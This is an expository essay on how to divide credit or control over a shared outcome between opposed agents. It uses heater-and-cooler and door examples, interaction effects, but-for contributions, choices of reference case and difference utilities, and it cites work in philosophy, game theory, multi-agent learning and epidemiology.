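# Apportioning control over a shared outcome between competing goal-directed systems

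## What it means to share out control between opposed agents

When several people, machines or organisations act on the same thing, we may want to know how much of the result is due to each of them. Political scientists ask this about lobbies and laws, and computer scientists ask it about self-driving cars that collide. The question is harder when two agents have opposed goals, so that what is better for one is worse for the other, because their efforts then cancel. Two strong agents can both push as hard as they can and barely change the outcome. Perhaps each had a great deal of control, since without its push the outcome would have moved far in the other's favour, or perhaps neither had any, since neither achieved its goal.

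William Powers, whom the blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes, described conflict as two control systems acting on the same quantity but aiming for different values of it. In his example, two people reach opposite sides of a swinging door at the same moment. Each sees the door moving the wrong way and pushes harder. Powers thought that the better the two control systems are, the more violent the conflict becomes.

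Miller and Cannon (2018), in *Combined mechanisms of neural firing rate homeostasis*, produced such a deadlock in a simulated neuron. Two feedback mechanisms regulated its firing rate, one by adjusting the neuron's firing threshold and the other by adjusting the strength of its excitatory inputs. In the simplest design, each mechanism adds up its error over time and keeps adjusting until the rate reaches its own target. If the rate is at one mechanism's target but not the other's, the second mechanism keeps adjusting, which moves the rate away from the first target and makes the first mechanism adjust in response. Both adjustments then grow without limit, a failure known as wind-up. In one run with cruder, on-off feedback, the firing rate looked well regulated while the threshold and input strength both climbed beyond what a living neuron could reach. *Social Control* (2021), a chapter on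 interacting control systems, warns more generally that the shared variable in a conflict can appear to be under control when it isn't.

Lobbying is a more familiar example. Dür notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) that a group that fails to move a law its way may still have had influence, because it may have held off a rival and prevented a worse outcome.

### Agents, goals and comparisons

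An agent here is a system that acts on the outcome in pursuit of a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as the systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A heater left running fails this test on its own, because it would keep running even if it chilled the room. The heater together with the person minding it passes, because that person would then switch it off. Below, "the heater" and "the cooler" each refer to a device together with the person minding it.

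A goal is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses such a ranking to define optimisation power, which measures in bits how unlikely an outcome at least as good would have been if nobody had aimed at it. The outcome is whatever the goals rank, such as a temperature or, when chance is involved, the probability of an event.

Game theory has an exact definition of opposed players. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, call a two-player game adversarial if, for any two ways σ and τ in which the pair might act, u₁(σ) ≥ u₁(τ) exactly when u₂(σ) ≤ u₂(τ), where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs. They prove that if the players can randomise and the condition also holds for the resulting gambles, then u₂ = −αu₁ + β for some positive α. One can therefore choose the units and zero points of the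 payoffs so that they always sum to zero.

The condition on gambles excludes some pairs of agents that rank every outcome in opposite orders. Suppose the heater's side values every degree of warmth equally, while the cooler's side loses one point for each degree from 20 up to 25 and three points for each degree above that. The two rank all temperatures in opposite orders. Now suppose they can have either a certain 25 degrees or an even chance of 20 or 30. The heater's side is indifferent, but the cooler's side prefers the certainty, because it loses 5 points at 25 degrees and an average of 10 with the gamble. So the two are not wholly opposed. Two thermostats set to 18 and 25 degrees are not wholly opposed either, because they disagree only between those settings. At 30 degrees, both would cool the room. The rest of this discussion assumes that each extra degree is always as good for the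 heater's side as it is bad for the cooler's.

Any claim about what an agent did compares the actual situation with another one, the reference case. A statement about that other situation is a counterfactual, an account of "what would have happened otherwise" (Mu and Najib, 2026, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*). There is no single obvious reference case. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discusses definitions that compare the world with one where the system does not exist, or where its parts are in random disorder. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* has a reference agent that can output a "null action" and let the environment run its default course. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare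 what agents did with the best they could have done. These reference cases can differ even in ordinary situations. For example, a guard who stands idle in a doorway still obstructs it, unlike a guard who is absent.

Coalition worth extends the comparison to sets of agents. It is the outcome when the members of the set act as they did and everyone else follows the reference case. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of several learning agents, uses this definition, with a baseline policy as the reference case. Members of a coalition need not co-operate, so a heater and a cooler form one whenever both are running.

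An example from Mu and Najib shows how strongly a coalition's worth depends on the reference case. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they are certain to crash. If both had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6, so the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib's reference case is the action that makes a crash least likely, which here is braking. The empty coalition is then worth 0.12. Car 1 alone is worth 0.6, because car 2 brakes but may fail to stop. Car 2 alone is worth 0.2, and both together are worth 1. If the reference case is instead that a car is absent from the junction, the first three values drop to 0, because a crash is impossible without both cars.

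### A room and a door

Two small cases are enough to test most measures. In the first, a heater and a cooler are in the same room. In the second, an opener tries to open a door and a blocker tries to keep it shut, and the outcome is the chance that the door opens. In the reference case, the device is off or the person is away.

| | Neither acts | Heater or opener alone | Cooler or blocker alone | Both act |
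|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 20° | 30° | 12° | 22° |
| Room, 24-degree variant | 20° | 30° | 12° | 24° |
| Room, tied variant | 20° | 30° | 10° | 20° |
| Door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each row lists the worths of the four possible coalitions. The 24-degree variant differs from the original room only in its last entry, which can no longer be found by adding the others. In the tied variant, the devices cancel exactly, so the temperature is the same as with both off. In the door case, the blocker makes no difference alone, because the door stays shut anyway if nobody tries to open it.

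### Three questions in one phrase

"Share of control" combines at least three separate questions. One is how much of what happened is due to each agent. Answering it requires taking a particular past result, such as the 22 degrees, and comparing what each agent actually did with that agent's reference case.

How much each agent could have changed the outcome is a different question, because it includes options the agent never used. If the heater had a higher setting that would have brought the room to 27 degrees against the same cooler, its owner could have made the room five degrees warmer than it was. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes power in a related way, as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions.

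In the philosophical thought experiments known as Frankfurt cases, an outcome seems to be due to an agent who could not have changed it. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples* retells one in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to Alice, a neuroscientist has implanted a chip that would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. The post uses the case to argue against definitions of optimisation that rely on comparing the world with and without the optimiser.

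Control can also mean what an agent can secure however the other responds. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use a coin game to show how this differs from being able to change the outcome when the other's choice is held fixed. Two players each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's pick, and the event at issue is a mismatch. Suppose one picks heads and the other tails. Given the other's pick, either could have prevented the mismatch by switching, so both count as "causally" responsible for it. But neither has a strategy that prevents a mismatch whatever the other does, so neither alone is "forward" responsible, a label reserved for the smallest groups that have such a strategy. A third notion, between these two, covers groups that could have made sure of preventing the event from some point in the play onward, given what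 their members knew at that point. Opposed agents seldom know each other's next move, so an agent may have had no way to secure an outcome even if, in hindsight, a different choice would have produced it.

An agent can get the outcome it wants without having any control over it. One method in lobbying research, which Dür reviews, compares the outcome with each group's ideal and treats closeness as influence. By that method, an unplugged heater would score well in a heatwave because the room would be warm anyway. Dür sees the same risk of error when public opinion already supports a lobby's position.

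The four numbers in each row of the table mainly help show what is due to each agent. They are enough to answer the other two questions only if the agents have no options besides acting and not acting. Otherwise, one also needs the outcomes of moves that nobody made.

### What one might ask of a share

Proposals for dividing blame or credit often list properties that the division should have. *MACIE* gives such a list for the Shapley share, which averages an agent's effect over the orders in which agents could join. Triantafyllou and colleagues and *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) also draw their lists from cooperative game theory. These lists suit agents that form a team or at least share blame, but they fit opposed agents less well.

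The usual starting point is that the shares should add up to the total. In the room, the total to divide is the change of 2 degrees, not the final 22, because the room was already at 20 degrees before either agent acted. Mu and Najib subtract a baseline in the same way. The crash was certain, but it would still have had a probability of 0.12 if both cars had braked, so they distribute only the remaining 0.88. Triantafyllou and colleagues also state a weaker requirement, that the shares never exceed the total. Percentages are awkward when agents are opposed, because the total can be smaller than either agent's own effect. The heater alone adds 10 degrees, which is 500 per cent of the net change, and in the tied room the net change is zero, so percentages are undefined.

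Equal agents should get equal shares. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, this means that renaming the agents doesn't change how much blame each one gets. Triantafyllou and colleagues ask that any two agents get the same blame if they make the same difference to every group of the others. Neither version quite covers the tied room, where one device adds 10 degrees and the other removes 10. Their shares should presumably be equal in size and opposite in sign.

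An agent should be assigned zero control if it has no effect on the outcome, whichever other agents are present. If having no effect in just some combinations of agents were enough, the blocker would get zero even though it cut the door's chance of opening from 1 to 0.4.

The sign of a share should show which way the agent pushed the outcome. The blame scores of Triantafyllou and colleagues are never negative, which suits a team that has fallen short of a common aim, but such scores would hide the fact that the heater and the cooler were working against each other. Triantafyllou and colleagues also ask that an agent's blame not rise when it switches to a policy that improves the joint performance. This condition has no obvious counterpart here, since the heater and the cooler have no common measure of improvement.

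The answer should also not depend on the units. In Fahrenheit, the room goes from 68 degrees with both devices off to 86 with the heater alone and 53.6 with the cooler alone. The Celsius changes of +10 and −8 become +18 and −14.4, and their ratio stays the same. The raw readings should not be divided, because their ratio depends on the unit: 30/20 is 1.5, but 86/68 is about 1.26. The same applies to payoffs, whose unit and zero point are set by convention. A stricter requirement would be that the answer also stay the same under nonlinear changes of scale, such as replacing a probability with its logarithm.

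Finally, one might want the division of control not to depend on whether several agents are counted as one. Suppose the heater is really two small heaters on separate plugs. The cooler's share should be the same whether they count as one agent or two, and the small heaters' shares should add up to the large one's. This requirement is reasonable only where regrouping doesn't change what the agents know or can do. Baier and colleagues treat a coalition as a single player that pools its members' knowledge. In the coin game, that changes what the players can achieve, because a single player who makes both picks can always make them match.

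## Checking whether the agents' effects can be separated

Some joint effects are easy to divide between their causes. Sober (1994) opens *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, with the example of a particle that accelerates under both gravity and an electrical force. The question is which force is more responsible for the acceleration.

Physics can separate the effects of gravity and electricity on an object's acceleration. Newton's law of gravity gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Since both are forces, the same equation, F = ma, gives the acceleration each would have produced without the other. Suppose these are 10 metres per second squared downwards for gravity and 8 upwards for electricity. The next step is to check that they add up to the actual acceleration, which is 2 downwards. They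 do, because forces obey what John Stuart Mill called the composition of causes: the joint result is the sum of what each would have produced alone. So gravity contributed 10 and electricity −8, counting downwards as positive. The method works even though the two forces oppose each other.

Sober contrasts this with a plant, whose height depends on both its genes and its environment. Without genes, or without soil, water and light, there would be no plant. Removing either cause removes the whole height, so this comparison always ends in a tie. One could instead change the breed or the fertiliser, but genes and environment have no common unit, so nobody can say in general which change is bigger.

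It may still be possible to say which cause made more difference. Suppose plants of breed A grow to 60 cm with the old fertiliser and 70 cm with the new one, while plants of breed B grow to 90 cm and 100 cm. Among these options, breed makes a difference of 30 cm and fertiliser a difference of 10 cm. These figures divide only the 40 cm by which a breed B plant on the new fertiliser exceeds a breed A plant on the old one. They don't show that genes contributed 30 cm of the 100 cm plant's height, or three quarters of it. If the grower had compared breed B with a breed that grows almost as tall, breed would have made hardly any difference, although the 100 cm plant and its genes would have been the same.

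For gravity and electricity, the two questions have the same answer, because each force has an obvious "off" state and has the same effect whether or not the other is present. A heater also has an "off" state, so we only need to check whether its effect depends on the cooler.

### Additive and interacting effects

In the original room, the heater adds 10 degrees whether the cooler is on or off. Its contribution is +10 degrees and the cooler's is −8, whichever device one switches on first.

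For two agents, the check takes one line of arithmetic. If w stands for coalition worth, the interaction effect is

w(both) − w(first alone) − w(second alone) + w(neither).

If this is zero, the effects are additive.

| | Effect of heater or opener alone | Effect of cooler or blocker alone | Interaction effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | +10 | −8 | 0 | +2 |
| Room, 24-degree variant | +10 | −8 | +2 | +4 |
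| Room, tied variant | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Door | +1 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

The tied room passes the check even though nothing changed overall. The 24-degree variant fails because the separate effects add up to +2 degrees, but the room warmed by 4. The heater adds 10 degrees if the cooler is off and 12 if it is on. The cooler removes 8 degrees if the heater is off and 6 if it is on. We can credit the extra 2 degrees to the heater and report +12 for the heater and −8 for the cooler, or we can count them as a loss for the cooler and report +10 and −6. Both pairs add up to 4, and the four temperatures give no reason to prefer either.

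Knowing the mechanism may not help. Suppose the devices share a weak power supply and the cooler loses a quarter of its power whenever the heater is on. The missing 2 degrees of cooling are then a failure of the cooler, but the heater caused that failure. Some rules divide an interaction effect, for example by averaging over the orders in which the agents could join, but such a rule adds something that the measurements don't contain.

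The problem is more serious in the door example. The blocker has no effect alone, so its whole effect is interaction. This is common in conflicts. A goalkeeper has no effect on the score until somebody shoots, and a veto has no effect until somebody proposes something. If agents make separate contributions only when their effects add, a purely defensive agent never makes one.

A result of zero is also limited to the settings that someone compared. Two devices whose effects add perfectly at full power may interfere with each other at half power.

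### How the scale can create or remove an interaction

Whether effects add also depends on how one measures the outcome. Suppose a draught gives the door a 0.1 chance of opening when nobody touches it. The chance is 0.8 with the opener alone, 0.05 with the blocker alone and 0.4 with both. Measured as changes in probability, the separate effects are +0.7 and −0.05, and the interaction effect is −0.35. But the opener multiplies the chance by 8 and the blocker halves it, whether or not the other is there. In logarithms to base 2, the opener contributes +3 and the blocker −1, which add up to the total effect of +2, so there is no interaction.

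When the agents are opposed, whether their effects are separable on the logarithmic scale depends on whose success is measured. They are separable if we measure the opener's success, the chance that the door opens. The blocker's success is the chance that the door stays shut, which is 0.9, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.6 in the same four situations. Measuring this instead only reverses the signs in probabilities, but in logarithms the interaction reappears, at about +1.5, so the effects are no longer separable.

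A change of scale can also create an interaction where there was none. In the original room, the effects add in degrees. If they added in the logarithm of absolute temperature, the room with both devices on would be at about 21.7 degrees, so the actual 22 includes a small interaction on that scale. In the 24-degree variant, the effects add on any scale where the step from 24 to 30 degrees is as large as the step from 12 to 20.

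For the original door, without the draught, no rescaling that keeps the outcomes in order can remove the interaction. The blocker alone leaves the chance at 0, which is no change on any scale. With the opener present, the blocker lowers the chance from 1 to 0.4, which is a change on every scale that keeps the outcomes in order.

Whether the effects can be separated also depends on the reference case. With braking as the reference case, the worths for the two cars at the snowy junction were 0.12, 0.6, 0.2 and 1. The interaction effect is then 0.32 in probabilities but zero in logarithms, because one car's failure to brake multiplied the chance of a crash by 5 and the other's by 5/3, whether or not the other car braked. With absence as the reference case, no scale separates the cars' effects.

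When agents are wholly opposed, there is a good case for using their payoffs as the scale. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser's theorem fixes those payoffs except for their unit and zero point, and changing either cannot make a zero interaction non-zero or a non-zero one zero. If every degree matters equally to both sides, the agents' effects add in payoffs exactly when they add in degrees. If the opener and the blocker care only whether the door opens, their average payoffs change linearly with the probability that it opens, so the draughty door does have an interaction on the payoff scale. An engineer studying the latch might still prefer logarithms, but would then be apportioning something other than what the agents are competing over.

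### Whether one cause can be more of a cause than another

People still rank causes even when their effects don't add. Some philosophers think these rankings reflect a further fact about how much each cause contributed.

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, defends a version of this view. Causing, on this account, is all-or-nothing, but contributing to a causing has degrees. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, neither surrounds it "more" than the other, yet Alice contributes more to the surrounding if she has longer arms. Kaiserman's best case is a committee of four whose chair has two votes and whose other members have one each. They vote unanimously to keep some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The injury doesn't split into parts, and no single vote made any difference, because the motion would have passed without it. Even so, it seems that the chair contributed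 more. (Kaiserman quotes Sober as treating contribution and difference-making as one issue, but Sober says this only about the Newtonian case.)

To quantify this, Kaiserman takes a set of events that were together enough for the effect but would not have been if any one were missing. Each event's degree of contribution is the probability of the effect given that event, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the events in the set. In the committee, suppose that, given one member's support, each of the others is equally likely to vote for or against. The motion then passes with probability 0.875 given the chair's support and 0.625 given an ordinary member's. The chair and one ordinary member together have the three votes needed, so their votes form such a set, and their degrees of contribution are 0.875/1.5 ≈ 0.58 and 0.625/1.5 ≈ 0.42.

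In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) apply the formula to a car crash that a drunk driver and a rainstorm caused together. If the crash had a probability of 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the storm, their degrees of contribution are 0.82 and 0.18. If the storm were severe and the driver only slightly drunk, the storm would have the higher degree. The probability of the crash given the storm depends partly on how likely the driver was to be drunk, so a cause's degree of contribution depends on circumstances outside it. Beebee and Kaiserman accept this, and conclude that the measure does not neatly separate soldiers from the civilians who support them.

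The formula has a worse problem with opposed agents. If the door opens even though the blocker was leaning on it, the blocker's effort isn't among the events that were together enough to open it, since the rest would have been enough without it. Kaiserman leaves the score undefined for anything that isn't a cause of the effect, so the formula divides credit only among the causes of what happened and can't record that the blocker nearly prevented it.

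Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, also starts from the idea that contributions differ in size, as when strong and weak workers lift a plank together, but finds that it leads to opposite answers. Two assassins, unaware of each other, each shoot a victim. In one version, a single bullet is enough to kill. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. If causing means producing the effect, each assassin contributes more in the first version, because each bullet could kill on its own. If causing means that the effect depends on the cause, each contributes more in the second, because either assassin could have saved the victim by not shooting. Bernstein sees no principled rule for choosing between these readings.

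If death counts as a coalition worth of 1, each assassin alone has an effect of 1 in the first version, and the interaction effect is −1. In the second version, each alone has an effect of 0, and the interaction effect is +1. The puzzle arises because the interaction belongs to neither assassin, as in the 24-degree room. It doesn't come from opposition, since the assassins want the same outcome.

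Using a common unit does not solve the problem either. In another of Bernstein's cases, a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician then presses the launch button. The scientist transferred far more energy to the weapon, but the politician seems more responsible for the launch. Energy is therefore the wrong quantity to use here, even though it can be measured and added up.

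Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reject the idea that causation comes in degrees, though Beebee had defended Kaiserman's measure five years earlier. People in experiments often pick the middle of the scale when asked whether one thing caused another, which is one reason to believe in degrees. But Baron and colleagues cite work by O'Neill and others in which people gave these answers with low confidence, which suggests that they were unsure whether there was a cause at all.

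Baron and colleagues' main argument is that we don't need degrees of causation to explain anything. Suppose two people each release ten litres of toxic liquid by a lake, and all of the first person's liquid ends up in the water but only a drop of the second's does. The first person is more to blame, but we can explain this by saying that they caused more pollution, without adding that they were "more of a cause". In general, whatever makes one thing more of a cause (a higher probability, say, or being harder to do without) can explain the difference in blame directly. An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would eliminate causation itself, or anything else that has an analysis. Baron and colleagues reply that this argument shows only that we can do without degrees, and they argue separately that we should.

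Baron and colleagues use their own paper as an example. Suppose one author had the idea and did little else, another put in most of the hours on work that someone else could have done, and another wrote most of the words. We can't say who contributed more until we specify more of what. A defender of degrees could accept this and say that there are several kinds of degree, as Kaiserman has suggested. Baron and colleagues then ask why all of these should count as degrees of *causation*, unless there are just as many kinds of causation.

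The defender might instead combine the different respects into one overall ranking. Against this, they cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating the respects as voters and the causes as candidates. The theorem shows that no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a complete overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimity and not letting one respect always decide. But it applies only when there are at least three candidates. With only a heater and a cooler to rank, counting the respects in which each ranks higher would satisfy all the conditions. The argument from the co-authors still holds, since someone would have to choose which respects to count.

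The advice to say "more of what" works well for the lake, where the pollution from each person adds up. It also works for the original room, where the heater caused 10 degrees of warming and the cooler caused 8 degrees of cooling, and we don't need to ask which was more of a cause of the 22-degree temperature. In the 24-degree room, though, the question "how much warming did the heater cause?" has two answers, 10 and 12 degrees, and avoiding talk of degrees of causation doesn't help us choose between them.

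## Removing one agent at a time

One way to choose between the two answers for the 24-degree room is to start from what actually happened, with the cooler on, and take the heater away. This gives the heater's but-for contribution:

but-for contribution of an agent = w(everyone) − w(everyone except that agent).

Here w is again coalition worth, so the agent that is left out follows its reference case.

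| | Heater or opener | Cooler or blocker | Sum | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 22 − 12 = +10 | 22 − 30 = −8 | +2 | +2 |
| Room, 24-degree variant | 24 − 12 = +12 | 24 − 30 = −6 | +6 | +4 |
| Room, tied variant | 20 − 10 = +10 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Door | 0.4 − 0 = +0.4 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

In the original room, the contributions add up to the change of 2 degrees. As percentages of that change, they are 500 and −400, which add up to 100 but are useless as shares. If the cooler were a little stronger and removed 9.9 degrees, the heater's percentage would jump to 10,000, even though the heater was doing the same thing as before. The contributions in degrees make sense even in the tied room, and the problem comes only from dividing them by the net change.

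One could instead divide the size of each effect by the sum of the sizes, which gives the heater 10/18, or 56 per cent, and the cooler 44 per cent. These are shares of that sum, not of the result, and they depend on how one counts the agents. Suppose the heater consists of an element that adds 15 degrees and a fan that removes 5. If we count these separately, the cooler's share falls to 8/28, or 29 per cent, although nothing in the room has changed.

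In the 24-degree room, the contributions add up to 6 degrees, but the room warmed by only 4. The extra 2 degrees are the interaction effect. It requires both devices, so it disappears whichever one we remove, and we count it twice. With two agents, the but-for contributions always add up to the total change plus the interaction effect. At the door, where the interaction effect is −0.6, they add up to −0.2, even though the chance of opening rose from 0 to 0.4.

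Removing one agent at a time gives the blocker credit for its work, which we would miss by looking only at what each agent does alone. But the method fails when agents are redundant. If two blockers are leaning on the door and either could hold it shut alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

### What to put in the agent's place

The obvious reference case for a heater is "off", but choosing one for the blocker is harder. Suppose that instead of leaning on the door, the blocker could have stood idly in the doorway, leaving a 0.7 chance of the door opening, or wedged a chair under the handle, leaving a 0.1 chance.

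| Reference case | Chance of opening | Blocker's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1 | −0.6 |
| Idle in the doorway | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Random choice of standing, leaning or wedging | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best alternative (the chair) | 0.1 | +0.3 |

Depending on the row, the same push was a large obstacle, a small one, no obstacle, or a help to the opener.

Comparing the outcome with and without the blocker is natural for somebody deciding whether to employ it or keep it out of the building. This comparison works less well when other agents rely on the missing one. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that work by reading each other's messages. Deleting an agent changes what the later agents read, so the comparison measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of the message it sent. The resulting error is the same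 for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect which message looks best. But the error differs between points in the run, which distorts comparisons between agents, and more data doesn't reduce it.

Using an idle agent as the baseline separates the effects of the agent's actions from those of its presence, but someone has to decide which action counts as doing nothing.

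A random choice avoids treating one action as special, but it requires a list of options and their probabilities. If we add the option of holding the door open for the opener, the average chance rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and the blocker's contribution falls from 0 to −0.15. Measures of optimisation in bits have the same difficulty, because they need a default distribution. Chen and colleagues use the agent's own habits instead, sampling other messages it might have sent and comparing the results. This works well for training, but an agent's choices score zero on average against its own habits, so an agent that always made the same excellent move would get no credit for it.

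Comparing an agent's action with the best alternative suits questions of blame, which is why Mu and Najib used it for the cars at the junction. An agent that plays perfectly scores zero, so the score measures missed opportunities rather than control. "Best" is also ambiguous when agents are opposed, since the chair is the blocker's best option and the opener's worst. Comparing with the agent being absent or idle is a better way to find how much of an outcome was due to each agent, provided one specifies which of the two was used.

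### Removal as a way to reward agents

Engineers have long used removal for a different purpose. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, wanted many learning agents to serve one overall goal, G. If each agent's reward is G itself, the agent can hardly tell what difference its own action made, because so many others affect G too. They therefore rewarded each agent with

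G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with this agent's action set to a fixed value).

They named this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles how much G would change if the agent had never existed. In one experiment, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, which was best with a moderate crowd. Agents rewarded with G took 6,500 weeks to settle on a good pattern, more than 30 times as long as agents rewarded with the wonderful life utility.

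The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any change in its action alters its reward and G by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, use the name "difference utility" for any reward that subtracts from G something that depends only on the other agents' moves. All such rewards keep the agent's incentives in line with G, whatever the reference case. In the door example, wedging the chair instead of leaning lowers the chance of opening by 0.3 whichever row of the table one uses. But the reference case doesn't cancel out when apportioning control, because that requires the contribution itself, not the difference between two options.

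The choice of reference case matters even in engineering, because it affects how well the agents learn. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer used a version of the bar problem where agents could attend several nights. They tried replacing an agent's choice with three fixed values: no nights, all seven, and an average of the possible choices. The average worked well however many nights agents attended. "No nights" did slightly worse as agents attended more often, and "all seven" did badly when they attended only a few nights.

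These systems have a common goal, which a heater and a cooler lack. Using the temperature in place of G can give odd results. In the full theory, Wolpert and colleagues reset the agent and everything it affects. If the heater and cooler respond to each other, resetting either one means switching both off, so each scores 22 − 20 = +2, although they pushed the temperature in opposite directions. In the bar experiment, Wolpert and colleagues reset only the agent's own choices. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) likewise leaves out effects that pass through what other routers learn or observe, but such effects can be most of what happens when the other agent is an opponent.

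### Whether the opponent reacts

So far, the cooler has kept running at the same power after the heater was removed. Now suppose it has a thermostat set to 18 degrees. With the heater on, the cooler runs at full power and can't get the room below 22. Without the heater, it has to remove only 2 degrees, so it runs at lower power and the room settles at 18. The heater's contribution is then 22 − 18 = +4, not +10.

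Both figures are correct. The +10 measures how hard the heater pushed against the cooling that actually took place, while the +4 measures how much colder the room would be without the heater, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to remove it.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show how to divide such an effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment. Applied to the room, their method begins by leaving the heater on while the cooler behaves as if it were gone. The room would be at 28 degrees instead of 22, a change of +6. Removing the heater while the cooler stays at this lower effort then takes the room from 28 to 18, a change of −10. Together these make −4, the full effect of removing the heater. (If the devices' effects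 interacted, the order of these steps would matter.)

Their example is a simulated patient with sepsis, whom a clinician and an AI system treat together. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one particular step. They attribute 45.6 per cent of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 per cent to its effect on the patient's condition. These percentages make sense as shares because both parts have the same sign. In the room example the parts have opposite signs, so the percentages would be −150 and 250.

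*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, explains why the separation matters when judging an agent. An AI's alternative recommendation might seem better for the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

There are also two ways to react to the heater's removal. The thermostat might follow the same rule as before, with only its actions changing, or the cooler's owner might learn that the heater is gone and choose a new rule. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call a change "post-policy" if it comes after the agents have fixed their rules, and "pre-policy" if they know about it before they choose. If the owner decides that cooling a 20-degree room isn't worth the electricity, the heater's contribution takes a third value.

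| What stays the same when the heater goes | Temperature without the heater | Heater's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The cooler's actions | 12° | +10 |
| The cooler's rule | 18° | +4 |
| Only what the owner wants | 20° | +2 |

In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker chooses whether to go to university, and a firm that can't see whether the worker is lazy decides whether to offer a job. If somebody forces the worker to go and the firm doesn't know, the worker's expected payoff may be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on the hiring rule the firm had already adopted. If the firm knew in advance that everyone had to go, it couldn't use a degree to judge laziness. With these payoffs, it would hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff would be 3.5. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to contests with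 several opponents, where some may know about the change and others may not.

One argument for letting opponents choose again is that, under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the cooler and its owner count as an agent because they are ready to adapt, and holding the cooler's rule fixed ignores this. But the further back we let the opponent choose, the less the answer describes the contest that took place. If the owner would have switched the cooler off without the heater, the heater's contribution is calculated as 2 degrees, even though it in fact overcame 8 degrees of cooling.

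The thermostat makes the heater's contribution smaller because the cooler has a target it can reach. A wholly opposed cooler would want the room as cold as possible and would never ease off. It might plug a second cooling unit into the heater's empty socket and bring the room down to 9 degrees, which would raise the heater's contribution to 13. In general, if a wholly opposed agent makes its best response to the other's removal, the removed agent's contribution in its own favour is at least as large as it would be with the opponent's actions held fixed, because the opponent could always have carried on as before. Some measures of power also rely on this kind of response.

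Holding actions fixed is more practical because it requires knowing only how the outcome depends on what everyone did. Letting an opponent react requires a model of the opponent or a way to run the contest again. Re-running is fairly easy with teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a pair in which one model thinks and another solves the problem. The thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward when the solver works alone, producing a new answer under the same policy. Chen and colleagues replace a chosen message and let the later agents finish the task from there. With four runs per message, their ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 runs. The correlation was only 0.29 for a model trained to predict the results. Apart from sampling error, the method is exact only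 if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, and it would usually lack an opponent's private plans.

### Dividing an outcome between two risk factors

The double counting in the 24-degree room example also occurs in epidemiology, when two exposures make each other worse. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask how to divide responsibility between smoking and asbestos when a worker exposed to both has already developed lung cancer. In the figures they use, workers' risk of lung cancer was 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.51 per cent with both.

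The usual measure for a single exposure is the probability of necessity, the chance that this person would not have become ill without it. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, this is the exposure's but-for contribution divided by the risk with both exposures: (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or 85 per cent, for smoking and (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51, or 79 per cent, for asbestos. These add up to 164 per cent because many workers became ill only through the combination, and their cases count in full for both exposures.

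Luo and colleagues avoid this by dividing responsibility separately for each way in which the cancer could have arisen:

| The worker would have developed cancer | Smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 50% | 50% |
| With either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Only if smoking | 100% | 0% |
| Only if exposed to asbestos | 0% | 100% |
| In any case | 0% | 0% |

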